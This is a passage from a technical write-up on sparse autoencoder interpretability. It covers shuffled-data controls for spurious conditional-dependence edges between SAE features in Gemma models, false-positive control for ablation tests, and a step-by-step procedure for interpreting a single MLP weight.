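With tens of thousands of input features, some will match an output feature by coincidence. Research on relationships between features within one SAE offers a way to estimate how many. It uses conditional dependence, which means that two features are still related once the values of all the others are known. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* shows that, for normally distributed variables, an L1-penalised regression of each variable on all the others can recover these relationships, with each non-zero weight becoming an edge in a graph.

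The post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applies this method to an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. It repeats the regressions on 30 random samples of text and on a shuffled copy of each sample. In the shuffled copies, every feature keeps its activations but on different tokens, so any edge found there is a coincidence.

| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges in real data | Edges expected by chance | Share expected by chance |
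|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Almost all the edges that a single sample could produce may be coincidences, but requiring an edge to appear in two samples removes most of them. Each sample had only 200 activations per feature, so a matrix fitted to millions of tokens should contain fewer chance connections. Some of the most stable edges formed recognisable groups, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be". However, stability is not evidence of causation, because two words that often occur together will do so in every sample.

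*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) applies a similar method to SAEs for Gemma models, using general web text and a biology dataset. The resulting graphs were sparse and stable, and many small neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Neither the similarity of the features' directions nor the raw correlations between their activations explained the graphs well. Only some of the structure appeared in both datasets. A weight in W may likewise depend on the text used to fit it.

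These graphs can be used to identify groups of input features whose weights in W are hard to separate, but they don't describe what an MLP layer does, because they connect features at the same point in the model. The same shuffling would also work for W. Refitting W after shuffling the input features would give the distribution of weights that arise by chance, at the same penalty and with equally rare features.

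Ablation tests need similar protection when many are run. Testing 10,000 weights with no effect at the 5% level would produce about 500 false positives. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, calls current feature validation "largely correlational and ad hoc" and proposes tests based on paired ablations that limit the share of discoveries that are false. The method tests features, but it could be adapted to test the connections between them.

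### Reading one weight

Someone who wants to know what the weight of −0.21 means could proceed as follows:

1. Read passages in which A, B and feature 505 are active, including weakly. The "and not" reading depends on how active A is after a quotation.
2. Multiply the weight by B's activation on those tokens and compare the result with A's contribution and with the usual activation of feature 505.
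3. Refit the row on different text, and again without the input features that often occur with B. If the weight changes sign or moves to another feature, interpret those features as a group.
4. Shuffle B's activations across tokens and refit several times. If −0.21 is no larger in size than the shuffled weights, it may be a coincidence.
5. Calculate the average slope from B to feature 505, using the value before the threshold, and check that it is negative.
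6. Switch off B on tokens after a quotation and run the real layer. An increase of about 0.21 times B's activation, again before the threshold, supports suppression. If nothing changes, the weight is a correction for something else.
7. Repeat the previous step with A switched off as well. If B's effect changes a lot, the layer combines the two features nonlinearly, and no single weight can describe the connection.
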